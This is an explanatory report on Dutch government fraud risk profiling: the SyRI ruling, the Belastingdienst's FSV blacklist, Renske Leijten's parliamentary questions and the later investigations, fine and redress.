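# Renske Leijten on the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV) and risk profiling by the Dutch government

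## Renske Leijten, government risk profiling and the SyRI ruling

Renske Leijten (born 1979) is a Dutch politician of the Socialist Party (SP) who sat in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives, from 30 November 2006 to 4 July 2023. She studied Dutch language and literature in Groningen, chaired the party's youth organisation and entered parliament at 27, where she first worked mainly on public health. She later became nationally known through the childcare benefits scandal, which she and Pieter Omtzigt, then a Christian Democrat member, did much to expose. At the 2021 election, 143,924 people voted for her personally, about twice her previous best. She announced her departure on 1 July 2023. She said that she had decided in February and that a person can no longer function once frustration dominates.

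The scandal concerned Toeslagen, the benefits directorate of the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority. Between 2005 and 2019 the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraudulent childcare benefit claims and demanded that they repay the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. In one case officials classified 317 clients of a childminding agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters, although visits to its childminders had turned up no evidence of fraud. Almost all of the 317 had dual citizenship. Other parents had to repay everything because of a missing signature or an undeclared change in income. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws made the affair public in September 2018. The SP opened a hotline for victims and in August 2019 gave the state secretary for finance a "black book" based on 280 complaints. Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned over the affair on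 15 January 2021.

### How an agency chooses whom to check

No tax or benefits office can examine every claim in depth, so it has to choose which ones to check. It can draw cases at random, follow up tips, or compare records for contradictions, such as a claimant who receives social assistance as a single person and a health-care allowance as half of a married couple. It can also use profiling, which means checking people who have characteristics that seem to go with rule-breaking. Unlike a contradiction in the records, which concerns a specific person, a profile puts everyone who shares those characteristics under suspicion, including honest people.

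Debate about government risk profiling tends not to distinguish between a register, a model and a decision. A register holds signals, which are tips, suspicions and findings about named people or companies, verified or not. The Belastingdienst had one, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which it switched off three weeks after the SyRI ruling. A model turns data about people into a score, and it can flag somebody whom nobody has reported. The decision is what an official does next, such as opening an inquiry, stopping a payment or claiming money back.

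Each of these can fail separately. A flawless model would not have helped the parents who had to repay everything because of a missing signature, since the decision rule itself was at fault. Problems can also spread from one to another. A score may end up in a register as a suspicion, and an official who finds it there may take it for an established fact.

### How SyRI worked

Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) was a legal and technical instrument for linking government files to flag possible welfare, tax and labour fraud. It had a model and a register, and officials decided what to do with the results. The Hague District Court, which ended SyRI's use, described how it worked in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

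Dutch agencies were linking files long before SyRI had a specific legal basis. In the Waterproof project, launched in 2005, they used water consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticised the project, an investigation service moved the linking into a closed environment called the "black box", which ran until 2010. An amendment to the SUWI Act, the law that organises the work and income agencies, gave SyRI a legal basis from 1 January 2014.

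To start a SyRI project, at least two bodies from a fixed list had to form an alliance and send a request to the Minister of Social Affairs. The list consisted of municipalities, the employee insurance agency UWV, the Social Insurance Bank, the Belastingdienst, the immigration service and the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate. In the request, they set out the project's aim and duration, the data each would supply, and the risk model and indicators they wanted. The decree defines an indicator as any information that makes a particular circumstance plausible.

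The law allowed 17 categories of data. They covered a person's

- identity, housing, property, debts and work;
- taxes, pension rights, benefits and subsidies, education funding and grounds for exclusion from benefits;
- fines and other sanctions, compliance history, permits, and duties to integrate or to return to work;
- health insurance, though only whether the person had it.

The seventeenth category was trade data, about companies.

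The Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that also coordinates data exchange for municipalities, linked the data. It merged the files and replaced names, citizen service numbers and addresses with codes, keeping the key in a separate file. Then it ran the coded data against the model. The State explained in court that each indicator carried points, that less likely indicators carried more, and that a case scoring below a preset cut-off produced no hit. The Inlichtingenbureau decoded the flagged cases, sent them to the Inspectorate's analysis unit and had four weeks to destroy the data it still held.

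In the second stage, human analysts examined the decoded data, removed what they considered false hits and chose the cases worth investigating. For each case, the minister issued a risk report containing the finding that a named person or company posed an increased risk of misusing public funds, committing tax or social security fraud or breaking labour law, and the analysis behind it. The reports went to the bodies that had asked for the project and, on request, to the police and the Public Prosecution Service. They stayed in a register for up to two years. By law, no agency could base an enforcement decision on a risk report alone.

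The minister announced each project in the Government Gazette, but people usually did not learn that there was a report on them. They found out automatically only if a check followed. Otherwise, they had to ask whether the register held one.

Despite its reach, the system was little used. The court counted five projects under the law, and the State confirmed at the hearing that it had applied SyRI only in so-called problem districts. For one of these, in Capelle aan den IJssel, the government said in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2020) that, as far as it could establish, the risk reports had led to no investigations.

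### The ruling of 5 February 2020

Four organisations brought the case: the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the civil rights network Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, the foundation Privacy First, and an umbrella group of psychotherapy and psychiatry practices. The trade union federation FNV joined them. Two writers and the Landelijke Cliëntenraad, a consultative council for users of the benefits agencies, also sued, but The Hague District Court declared their claims inadmissible because the writers could show no concrete link between SyRI and their own lives and the council had no legal personality.

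Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law, serves one of the listed aims, such as the country's economic well-being, and is necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, the interference must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve that aim. The court applied this test using principles from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), chiefly transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation.

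The court did not decide whether the law was accessible and foreseeable enough to provide a proper legal basis, because the safeguards already fell short on necessity. Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020), three practising lawyers, call this omission striking in their case note *SyRI-wetgeving in strijd met artikel 8 EVRM*. They also point to an apparent contradiction, since the court announced a full review of the legislation but said thirty paragraphs later that it owed the legislature restraint. They still defend the outcome, arguing that a milder order, such as a ban on secret risk models, would not have suited a test case in which the claimants had attacked the law itself.

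The State argued that SyRI only compared existing, factual data, using a simple decision tree to look for discrepancies. It said the system did not predict anything about anyone or learn by itself. It also argued that the Inspectorate had validated the model, that the lists of bodies and data were closed, that coding and deletion rules protected people's privacy, and that earlier case law accepted file linking as a way to select cases for inspection. The State added that the model and its indicators had to stay secret because citizens could otherwise adjust their behaviour to them.

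The Hague District Court agreed with the State on several points. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the need was pressing, since the State had put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and nobody disputed the figures. The claimants objected that the projects had produced no results, but the court held that the Convention does not require proof of effectiveness in advance.

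The State's defence failed because the model and its indicators were secret, so the judges could not tell whether SyRI was the simple comparison that the State described. They assumed in the State's favour that SyRI used no deep learning, but noted that the law allowed for it. The legislation did not specify which facts justified the conclusion that someone posed a higher risk. The legislative history offered a few examples, such as a person with several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood who registers multiple vehicles in a short time. The court also could not see how the Inspectorate had validated anything. The judges wrote that it was hard to understand how people could defend themselves against a risk report, or how those whose data had gone through the system without a hit could know that this had happened on correct grounds.

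Purpose limitation means that an agency collects data for a stated purpose and does not reuse them for an incompatible one. Data minimisation means that it collects no more than the purpose requires. The court considered the purpose in the law specific enough, but objected to its combination with 17 broad categories of data, which made it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". Each participating body judged whether it was necessary to supply its own files, and nobody independent made an overall assessment before the minister approved a project. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding. The Inspectorate sat on the steering group, could take part in projects itself, and made the final selection of cases. Before the GDPR applied, the State had carried out a data protection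 impact assessment, a written analysis of privacy risks, for the law as a whole, but it carried out none for the separate projects.

The court therefore ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. It left in force the article that lets the same bodies exchange data in general, and it refused to order the State to publish its risk models or destroy the data.

The court did not establish whether SyRI discriminated, so the ruling is not proof that it did. The claimants had argued that a system used only in poor neighbourhoods will find more irregularities there and so confirm the reputation that led the government to target them. Philip Alston, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, supported the claimants with a brief. The American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2020) reported that he afterwards hailed the judgment as a "clear victory". The judges saw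 a real risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for instance against people with a lower income or an immigration background. They could not establish whether the safeguards neutralised that risk, again because they could not examine how the system worked. They added that using SyRI in problem districts was not unlawful in every case.

The court also declined to say whether a risk report is an automated decision, which the GDPR in principle forbids, though it held that such a report significantly affects a person's private life. The status of automated selection tools was still disputed in a 2025 Tweede Kamer debate.

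### From SyRI to "Super SyRI"

The government did not appeal. State Secretary Tamara van Ark explained why in a letter to parliament on 23 April 2020, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020). No SyRI projects were running, and her ministry would not consider new requests. She conceded that SyRI had not proved efficient or effective, which was part of her reason for accepting the judgment. But she read the ruling as support for using algorithms against fraud, provided the safeguards were adequate. Risk-based supervision would continue, and she wanted to explore a new instrument.

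That same year, parliament was considering a broader bill, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (law on data processing by partnerships), which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". It would give alliances of public bodies and private parties a legal basis for pooling and analysing personal data. In the SyRI-coalitie's *Brief SyRI coalitie inzake voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), the organisations behind the court case warned above all that the alliances could share suspicions, signals and complete blacklists as well as facts. The weaknesses of a register would then spread to every organisation with access to it.

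The House passed the bill on 17 December 2020. On the same day, it rejected a motion by Michiel van Nispen of the SP to seek fresh advice from the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, and from the data protection authority, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020). The president of the Senate then asked the Council for further advice after all, as a senator recalled in the Eerste Kamer's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024).

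The Senate passed the bill on 18 June 2024, and the explanations in the Eerste Kamer's *Stemming Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024) show that the decision was difficult for some. D66, a liberal party that had opposed the bill in the House, now supported it. Its senator argued that agencies had been sharing data for years under mutual agreements, and that a law with outside experts and a review after one year was better. GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, called the choice a dilemma. All but one of its senators voted against the bill because they thought the legal protection was still too weak. The Party for the Animals opposed the bill because the minister could not guarantee that it would not lead to another benefits scandal. The SP also voted against it.

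The law took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four alliances. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reported that people receive a notification as soon as the organisations exchange their data. On paper, this notification fixes one of the defects for which the court struck down SyRI. A companion act in the Staatsblad (2024), the official journal of Dutch law, lets the government create further alliances by decree only when the need is too urgent to wait for a statute. The government must then send parliament a bill as soon as possible.

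### The SP's position and Leijten's

Leijten was a member of the House when it voted on the bill, but the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020) records votes by party group, not by individual member. It shows that the SP opposed the bill and supported every amendment to tighten it that Van Nispen put to the vote, alone or with a colleague. It is fair to assume that Leijten shared her party's position, but the record contains no vote or statement of her own.

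Leijten's colleagues spoke for the SP on these subjects. In the 2018 debate printed as the Tweede Kamer's *Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens*, Van Nispen co-signed a motion asking the government to aim to publish algorithms that significantly affect citizens, and to audit those it had to keep secret. Kees Verhoeven of D66 and Kathalijne Buitenweg of GroenLinks introduced a second motion, without an SP signature, demanding the same openness and an audit for SyRI specifically. Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, answered that dishonest taxpayers could exploit a published risk analysis, an argument the State later repeated in court.

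The parliamentary questions of 26 April 2021 about the Inlichtingenbureau came from Leijten's SP colleague Van Kent, again not from Leijten herself. In *Vragen van het lid Van Kent* (2021), he asked why a private foundation handled such intimate data, whether the freedom of information law applied to it, and who bore final responsibility for its actions. He quoted its statement that its staff had no part in fraud investigations and merely passed "signals" to municipalities, and asked whether the government could rule out that municipal officials took such a signal for a finding of fraud.

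## The FSV blacklist and Leijten's questions of March 2020

On 10 February 2020, five days after the SyRI ruling, RTL Nieuws and Trouw sent the Belastingdienst questions about the FSV, its internal register of suspected fraudsters. The two state secretaries for finance, Hans Vijlbrief and Alexandra van Huffelen, first heard of the register on 18 February, when they received the draft answers to the press. Two days later they learned of a draft data protection impact assessment of the FSV that was more than a year old.

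On 27 February officials deleted the data of 143,574 people and organisations from the register. That evening they switched it off on the advice of the Ministry of Finance's data protection officer, who supervises the ministry's compliance with privacy law. The same day the state secretaries sent the House a progress letter on the Belastingdienst, and Leijten received answers to earlier questions about the benefits scandal. Neither mentioned the FSV. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatsecretarissen van Financiën* (2020), the letter and the shutdown had crossed. The ministers informed the House on 2 March, after RTL Nieuws published its story.

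Two days later, Leijten submitted the questions in Leijten (2020), *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën*. She numbered them 1 to 62 but skipped 42 and 43, so there are 60. Many quote the draft assessment by page and footnote. The government took four months to reply and apologised in April for the delay. Leijten, Vijlbrief and Van Huffelen (2020), a parliamentary paper under the same title, prints the questions with the answers of 10 July. By then the ministers had decided not to bring back the FSV, which had at first been taken out of use only "temporarily".

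### From office diary to national register

Sources give four different starting dates for the FSV. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, gave 2001 in its summary of the press reports. The Belastingdienst's *Uitleg van onderzoek naar gevolgen FSV-registratie*, a later explanation for people on the register, gives 2012. KPMG's *Rapportage verwerking van risicosignalen voor toezicht* (2020), which the ministers commissioned, gives 2013, and the ministers' letter of April 2020 gives 2014.

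Separating the software from the practice resolves much of the disagreement. Local tax offices first noted suspicions on paper and then in Excel sheets, which they developed into a "diary" for the intensive supervision of individuals, the dagboek PIT. Organised fraud against the tax system attracted more attention from 2001, and in 2009 the Belastingdienst made the diary available nationally, mainly because one office already had it. A software company later converted it into the FSV. The best-supported date for the conversion is 2013, because the FSV manual dates from October of that year and the Belastingdienst was already copying the FSV database for another purpose that year. The practice of recording suspicions therefore dates from roughly 2001, and the FSV itself lasted about seven years.

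As far as the ministers could establish, no outside supervisor ever examined what the FSV meant for people's privacy. The ministerial committee on fraud never discussed it either, according to its minutes.

### How a name got in and what followed

Staff in three parts of the Belastingdienst entered signals into the FSV: Toeslagen, the directorate for private individuals and the directorate for small and medium-sized businesses. The signals came from other tax officials, the police, municipalities, benefits agencies and members of the public, who sometimes reported anonymously. Officials added data the Belastingdienst already held, such as income and assets, and could write anything in a free-text field. They could also record that somebody was a childminder. Leijten asked why, and the ministers replied that this let staff check whether a childminder or childcare centre had appeared in an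 earlier report.

KPMG found that the threshold for an entry was low and poorly defined, and that the directorates had no common standard for recording or judging signals. The fraud desk at Toeslagen entered about one in ten of the messages it received, some 6,200 between 2014 and 2019, while some other desks entered everything. There was almost no procedure for recording the outcome of a check, and nobody cleaned the register before February 2020, so wrong and outdated signals stayed in it.

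An FSV entry was not supposed to decide a case by itself, but it could lead an official to process by hand a tax return or benefit application that a computer would otherwise have handled. The person might then face more questions and demands for proof. An entry could do more damage at Toeslagen, where staff at the fraud desk sometimes ticked a box marked "fraud" before anybody had investigated, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020). Because of staff shortages, the investigation might come much later or never.

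A finding of intent or gross negligence in the FSV also counted against people who asked for a personal plan to repay a benefit debt, although they could still use the standard 24-month plan. The government conceded that Toeslagen had applied this label too easily when deciding on such plans, and called the resulting harm unacceptable. KPMG considered the FSV an important administrative link, but not the root cause of these financial effects.

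People could end up in the FSV even if nobody suspected them of anything. For example, if a resident asked the municipality for help with debts, the municipality could lawfully request the resident's tax data from the Belastingdienst, and an official would log that request in the FSV. The ministers stressed that such requests had their own section and became signals only after further investigation. But authorised colleagues could see that there had been a request, and KPMG noted that staff could interpret it as a risk signal.

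According to the draft impact assessment, as Leijten quoted it, later processes treated a person's mere presence in the register as a signal, and took the difference between a signal and a request into account wrongly or not at all. If the resident then started a business and applied for a VAT number, the request for debt help could in principle count against them. The ministers did not say whether the FSV lists used in VAT checks excluded such requests.

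### Scale, access and a year's delay

Leijten asked whether the register had once held more than twice as many people as reported. The figures in Leijten and colleagues come close to that:

| | People | Legal entities | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clean-up | 244,273 | 85,350 | 6 | 329,629 |
| After the clean-up | 133,508 | 52,542 | 5 | 186,055 |
| Removed | 110,765 | 32,808 | 1 | 143,574 |

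The press figure of 180,000 "citizens" is close to the total after the clean-up, but that total includes companies. Leijten also feared that the clean-up had destroyed evidence that parents in the benefits scandal might need, but the data survived in a backup from 26 February that the Belastingdienst had secured.

The backup also made it possible to check whether people caught up in the scandal were in the register. The CAF teams pursued childminding agencies and other intermediaries suspected of organising fraud. The FSV listed, or had once listed, 52 of the 310 people in CAF 11, the Eindhoven case, and 2,284 of the 9,402 people in the other CAF cases. Most of these people got into trouble without an entry in the register, so the FSV alone cannot explain the scandal.

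In January 2019 more than 5,000 employees had access to the FSV. The ministers explained that managers assigned each employee a role, and an identity management system then granted every authorisation attached to it. Many roles included the right to consult the FSV because the Belastingdienst had treated it as standard for supervisory staff. In May 2019 the Belastingdienst began reducing the number of users, which stood at 1,229 when the FSV was shut down. Of these, 695 could see only whether there was a signal, and 534 could read, enter or change one. The identity management system also managed access to more than 900 other applications. Leijten asked whether the same problems could arise there, and the ministers answered only that each director decided which authorisations a role needed.

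The delay is harder to excuse than the breadth of access. The directorate for small and medium-sized businesses ordered the impact assessment in August 2018. The January 2019 draft concluded that the FSV no longer fitted the GDPR's basic principles and that its failure to separate requests from signals could stigmatise people, a "blacklist effect". When officials updated the draft in November 2019, they noted that they had still not carried out all the measures in it.

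The Belastingdienst's privacy officer and the ministry's data protection officer first saw the draft on 20 February 2020, and only because journalists had asked questions. Members of the conservative-liberal VVD asked how the data protection officer could then give advice within a day. The government replied that he had quickly seen that the FSV failed to meet the GDPR on essential points. The ministers accepted that the officer should have been involved a year earlier, and that the draft had been too narrow because it covered only the application and not what staff did with the data.

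### The blacked-out passage

The version of the draft that journalists obtained under the freedom of information law lacked a passage on page 9. The ministers restored it when they sent the document to the House on 2 March, so Leijten could quote it. The passage acknowledged that some uses of the FSV could count as profiling with "blacklist"-like effects. It said that other systems treated a name's presence in the FSV as a signal even though no risk had been objectively demonstrated, and warned of the attitude that where there is smoke, there is fire.

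Leijten asked how this could be a personal policy opinion, the category of internal advice that the law allowed the ministry to withhold. The ministers answered that a first legal review had classed it as one and a second had led to its release. In April they had said they were releasing it because they wanted to be as open as possible with the House. Neither answer explains the original classification. Whether a practice counts as profiling is a matter of judgement, but the use of the lists by other systems is a factual question, and the ministers themselves confirmed that two VAT products had used them. They did not say who had authorised the blacking out or what they thought of it.

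### Nationality and "contaminated" addresses

The FSV had no field for nationality, but staff could mention it in the free text. KPMG found 799 such mentions among 263,087 signals, 313 about the person concerned and 486 about someone else. KPMG cautioned that a mention does not show that nationality affected how officials treated anyone. Some mentions seemed to come straight from a tip-off, and nationality can matter for certain taxes.

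That caution is fair, but the count also leaves out whatever staff had written about the 143,574 people and organisations already removed, because the search covered the database after the clean-up. The count also could not show whether anybody had run searches or exports by second nationality, which is what Leijten had asked. The ministers could not trace how often staff had exported the free text.

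The government disclosed more in reply to questions that the SP group, rather than Leijten personally, put through the finance committee. It said that, according to former employees of a Belastingdienst data unit, searches by nationality had taken place in the past. It added that one selection rule for provisional income tax assessments had used nationality for the tax years 2012 to 2019, and that the Belastingdienst had stopped it completely on 15 May 2020. These answers concerned other systems, so they are not evidence about the FSV, but they show that a low count in the FSV's free text could not settle whether the Belastingdienst selected people by nationality.

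A footnote in the draft assessment also mentioned "contaminated" addresses and postcodes. The ministers explained that an address might be contaminated if hundreds of people or companies were registered there, or if the registration made no sense, as with a garage business in a residential tower. Staff had selected the label in 184 cases. Toeslagen had told its staff not to use the field, but the other directorates had no instructions about it. The ministers' examples are reasonable grounds to look more closely at a business. But the ministers gave no example of a contaminated postcode, which would cast suspicion on a whole neighbourhood, and did not say who kept such information.

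### From the register to the risk models

In question 23, Leijten asked how often the Belastingdienst had used FSV data as a source for risk models. The data and analytics department had put static FSV lists, copies fixed at a certain date, into two VAT products. The first, which used the lists until the summer of 2017, was meant to detect carousel fraud, in which traders move goods between EU countries and disappear with the VAT they have charged.

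The second assessed applications for VAT numbers. It checked whether the "relation" of the business, presumably the person or company behind it, had been in the FSV in recent quarters. If so, the official deciding on the application received a signal. If the model marked a case as risky, staff searched internal and public records and, if necessary, investigated whether the applicant was really running a business. The Belastingdienst later acknowledged that people in the FSV were more likely to be refused.

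Four offices tested this product from May 2017. In September 2019, eight months after the critical draft assessment, the Belastingdienst extended it to all offices. It stopped using the FSV list there only at the end of November. This appears to conflict with KPMG's finding, based on interviews, that from 2019 FSV data no longer fed the risk models for "mass data flows". Both can be true if applications for VAT numbers do not count as a mass flow, but a reader of KPMG's summary would not guess that every office was using such a list that autumn.

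The ministers addressed benefits in a single sentence, saying that in 2013 the Belastingdienst had used a copy of the FSV database to initially fill the risk classification model. Toeslagen used this model to score benefit applications and pick some for manual review. The ministers did not say which data the model took from the copy, which characteristics of applicants it weighed, or how it combined them into a score.

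KPMG described risk models at the Belastingdienst only in general terms, as models that use records of how officials handled earlier cases to predict which new ones are likely to contain errors. If those records contain unchecked suspicions, the model may rate people who resemble the suspects as risky. KPMG saw a risk of such bias where staff calibrate a model on distorted or unrepresentative data, and found that Toeslagen partly lacked quality measurements and feedback. These findings make the 2013 copy a serious concern, but they do not show how much the copy changed any score or how long its influence lasted.

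### Was this profiling?

The draft assessment cited a position adopted by the Belastingdienst's management in June 2018 that its profiles did not constitute profiling under the GDPR. Asked to explain, the ministers wrote that the risk models were based on objective characteristics, selected cases for manual handling, and did not make fully automated decisions about people.

This reasoning confuses two articles of the GDPR. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example to predict their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Processing can meet this definition even if a human makes the final decision. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Manual review may therefore help an agency comply with article 22, but the selection that precedes it can still be profiling. The difference matters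 because people can object to profiling by a public body, and extensive profiling that underlies significant decisions requires an impact assessment.

The VAT model used the result of an FSV search to mark applications as risky, which comes very close to the definition of profiling where the applicant was a person rather than a company. A model that scored benefit applications by their likelihood of error fits the definition more clearly. The Belastingdienst could reply that looking up a name on a list evaluates nobody, which is arguable for a search alone. Its position also fails on its own terms, because FSV entries were often unverified tips rather than objective characteristics. Nobody had put that position to the data protection officer as part of the draft assessment, since the document had skipped the usual review. Whether selection for review can amount to an automated decision is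 a separate question, which the SyRI court had left open a month before.

### What the government could not or would not answer

The Belastingdienst could not answer several of Leijten's questions because of how it had built the FSV. It could not trace what information from the register it had shared with which public bodies, how often staff had looked through colleagues' cases, or how often the CAF teams had consulted the register. The log recorded that a user had opened a screen, but not whether they had exported the data to Excel, where they could edit it and then put it back.

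KPMG could not fill these gaps. It worked for less than seven weeks and covered the FSV only from January 2019. It relied on documents, some 30 interviews and searches that the Belastingdienst ran for it. The SP group had objected to KPMG as too close to the Belastingdienst and asked why there was no formal audit. The government defended KPMG's independence and said that an audit needs a standard to test against. There were no up-to-date process designs to serve as that standard for the work in which staff used the FSV.

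The ministers withheld answers to other questions. They would not say whether the director responsible had earlier worked at Toeslagen, because they did not comment on individual employees. When Leijten asked who was responsible for giving 5,000 people access, they described the system of roles. When she asked whether "subjective valuations" in the draft pointed to prejudice against people or groups, they replied that officials weigh all the circumstances and do not always reach the same judgement.

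They also avoided a yes or no when she asked whether they would inform everyone in the register, and pointed to the right of access under the GDPR, which lets people ask what data an agency holds about them. By 8 July, 123 people and 29 legal entities had asked whether they were in the FSV. The others could not reasonably be expected to ask about a register they did not know existed. It took a motion in the House before the Belastingdienst began writing to them in March 2021.

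## What investigators found about the FSV, and the redress that followed

Leijten had asked in 2020 about informing the people in the register. The Belastingdienst did so after the House adopted a motion on 19 January 2021 by Lilian Marijnissen, who led the group of Leijten's party, the SP. A second Marijnissen motion, of 29 April 2021, asked the government to also tell people why they were in the register and whether the Belastingdienst had shared their data with other organisations.

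The operation took until September 2023. According to the Belastingdienst's *Burgers informeren over hun FSV-registratie en de reden daarvan*, more than 270,000 citizens received at least one letter. It gives a total of 276,661 letters, but this seems to be the number of recipients, since the first round took 202,011 letters and the second 258,731. The Belastingdienst never sent about 10,500 first letters and 12,500 second letters, mostly because the person had died or it had no address. The operation excluded companies with legal personality because the GDPR does not protect them. In the debate of 13 September 2022, printed as the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport Fraude Signalering Voorziening van de Belastingdienst*, Omtzigt said he had supported the first motion because he understood that it covered businesses too. Marnix van Rij, by then the state secretary responsible for the Belastingdienst,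 promised that businesses would also be informed.

Working out why each person was in the register was harder. Staff searched the text fields of about 340,000 entries for 3,848 keywords and sorted a fifth of the entries by hand. The most common reason was a deduction for health costs (48,796 cases), followed by a discrepancy in wages or payroll tax (28,161), a deduction for gifts (19,995) and a municipality's request for information (14,259). In 17,641 letters, the only reason given was that the entry came from the dagboek PIT, the FSV's predecessor, which didn't explain why the person had been registered. Further research found the reason for 2,124 of these.

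Even a correct reason could leave people puzzled. *Vormgeven aan schadebeleid*, an essay on the compensation policy by Kuipers, Huiting and colleagues, describes the case of the journalist Tahrim Ramdjan. His letter mentioned a tax return from 2013, when he was 15, and "project 1043", a programme against organised fraud. He didn't learn what had happened until he visited the Belastingdienst in the autumn of 2022, when an official told him that his mother had mistakenly paid too much on her return.

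### The data protection authority's findings and fine

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, published its investigation of the FSV in 2021. The violations, as Computable reported them at the time and Van Rij later summed them up in the House, concerned four principles of the GDPR:

- **Lawfulness.** The Belastingdienst had no legal basis for processing personal data in such a list. The AP considered this the most important violation.
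- **Purpose specification.** The FSV held fraud tips alongside municipalities' requests for income data, which, as AP chair Aleid Wolfsen pointed out, had nothing to do with fraud.
- **Accuracy.** Some of the data were wrong or out of date.
- **Storage limitation.** The Belastingdienst kept signals far too long.

The first violation was the only one that better management could not have fixed, because even a well-kept FSV with few users would still have lacked a legal basis. The government had taken a milder view a few months earlier, when Vijlbrief wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) that the Belastingdienst needed to record signals for its supervisory task and that the FSV had failed to meet "certain requirements" of the GDPR.

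Wolfsen said that people who did not know they were on the list could not defend themselves or have their names removed, and that the government had caused this gap in legal protection. In April 2022 the AP imposed a record fine of €3.7 million. Farid Azarkan of DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination, said victims cared little about a payment from one part of the government to another. When Romke de Jong of D66 presented the fine as a form of penance, the SP's speaker, Mahir Alkaya, asked what good it did anyone who had been on the list.

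### What an entry did to people

The consultancy PwC studied the consequences of the FSV on behalf of the Belastingdienst, one directorate at a time. *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021) covers people whom Toeslagen entered in the FSV between 2014 and 2019, and *Onderzoek effecten FSV Particulieren* (2021) covers those whom the directorate for private individuals entered. In both studies PwC drew a sample, reconstructed each case from the files and extrapolated to the whole group. It counted both the effects of the entry itself, for instance when another official misread it, and the effects of how officials handled the signal. It did not judge whether the suspicion in any case was justified.

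| | Toeslagen | Private individuals |
|---|---|---|
| People entered, 2014–2019 | 9,084 | 114,978 |
| Sample | 450 people | 480 entries |
| Marked "fraud" | 3,773 (42%) | 38,835 (34%) |
| Marked "1x1" | 4,108 (45%) | 45,442 (40%) |
| Marked "1x1" and refused help with debts | about 1,000 | about 3,900 |
| Sensitive data or nationality in the entry | about 500 | about 13,000 |

The clearest harm came from the "1x1" mark, which sent a person's debts to a special team in the collection department. Toeslagen applied the mark to cases of possible fraud, but collection staff treated it as proof. They could refuse a personal payment plan or an amicable debt restructuring, in which creditors agree to write off what a debtor cannot pay. Without a personal plan, people with a benefit debt were limited to the standard 24-month plan, whatever their means.

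The number of refusals the mark caused is less certain. At Toeslagen, PwC could not fully prove the link, because officials might have had other grounds. About 5,000 private individuals asked for debt restructuring or remission of a tax debt after their entry in the FSV. The Belastingdienst turned down about 3,900 who had the mark, although nobody had established intent or gross negligence. PwC thought this was too many to be a coincidence. A high refusal rate proves little by itself, since debtors without the mark may also have been refused often. But some collection staff confirmed in interviews that they had read the mark as proof, so there is good evidence that it led to refusals.

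At Toeslagen, much of the damage came from what officials did after making an entry. They put 4,343 people on a supervision list for an average of 4.8 years, and staff had to check every new application or change by hand. About 400 of the roughly 1,200 people whom Toeslagen cleared stayed on the list. In about 250 cases, officials stopped a benefit on the day of the entry without any investigation that PwC could find. About 500 of the roughly 2,300 people who sent in evidence never received a reply. PwC estimated that only about 1,100 of the 9,084 had suffered no material effects.

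Toeslagen concluded that about 5,800 of these people, or 64%, had received benefits unlawfully. "Unlawfully" meant only that the person had no right to the benefit or that the amount was wrong, regardless of intent. In about 4,000 of these cases, the file contained no report to explain the conclusion. Where there was a report, it often corrected the original judgement in the claimant's favour. PwC found dozens of routes for handling basically identical files, and considered this inconsistency, rather than the FSV, the root cause.

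By contrast, in 58% of cases at the directorate for private individuals, the entry followed a selection that officials had already made from tax returns, so the FSV recorded an existing suspicion. The directorate corrected about 60,100 people's returns, and PwC found hardly any reference to the FSV in the reasons for those corrections. About 7,400 people stayed under intensive supervision after the directorate had accepted their return, although PwC could not rule out that there were new grounds for this in some cases.

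For 5,608 people, an FSV entry had led to a supervision code, which led to another FSV entry. PwC saw no direct effect of these repeat entries, but warned that they could matter where a risk model used FSV data, because the model would then count one suspicion twice.

### Surnames, gifts and nationality

Van Rij told the House that the directorate first used a computer query to pick out returns that deviated from the rest, for example because of a large deduction. Officials then decided which of these to examine closely. They had no properly formulated policy, and no second person checked their choices. They did often have manuals, one of which included an instruction to pay extra attention to health-cost deductions by people whose surname ended in "-ić".

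Kuipers and colleagues quote other passages that listed as fraud risks "nationalities with a striking pattern of expenditure" and certain gifts to religious institutions by "allochtonen", a Dutch term for people of foreign descent. Rabin Baldewsingh, the national coordinator against discrimination and racism, said the criteria included donations to mosques.

PwC could not show that these instructions had caused the selection of particular people. Van Rij added that not every regional office used the manuals. In one investigation by the CAF anti-fraud teams, however, PwC found more than 35 spreadsheets listing people's first and second nationality, with an analysis of deductions by nationality. It also found that officials had used the results of such analyses to examine the returns of the groups concerned. In dozens of other e-mails and reports, officials treated traits such as nationality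 or outward appearance as signs of a fraud risk. PwC could not establish how often this had affected anyone.

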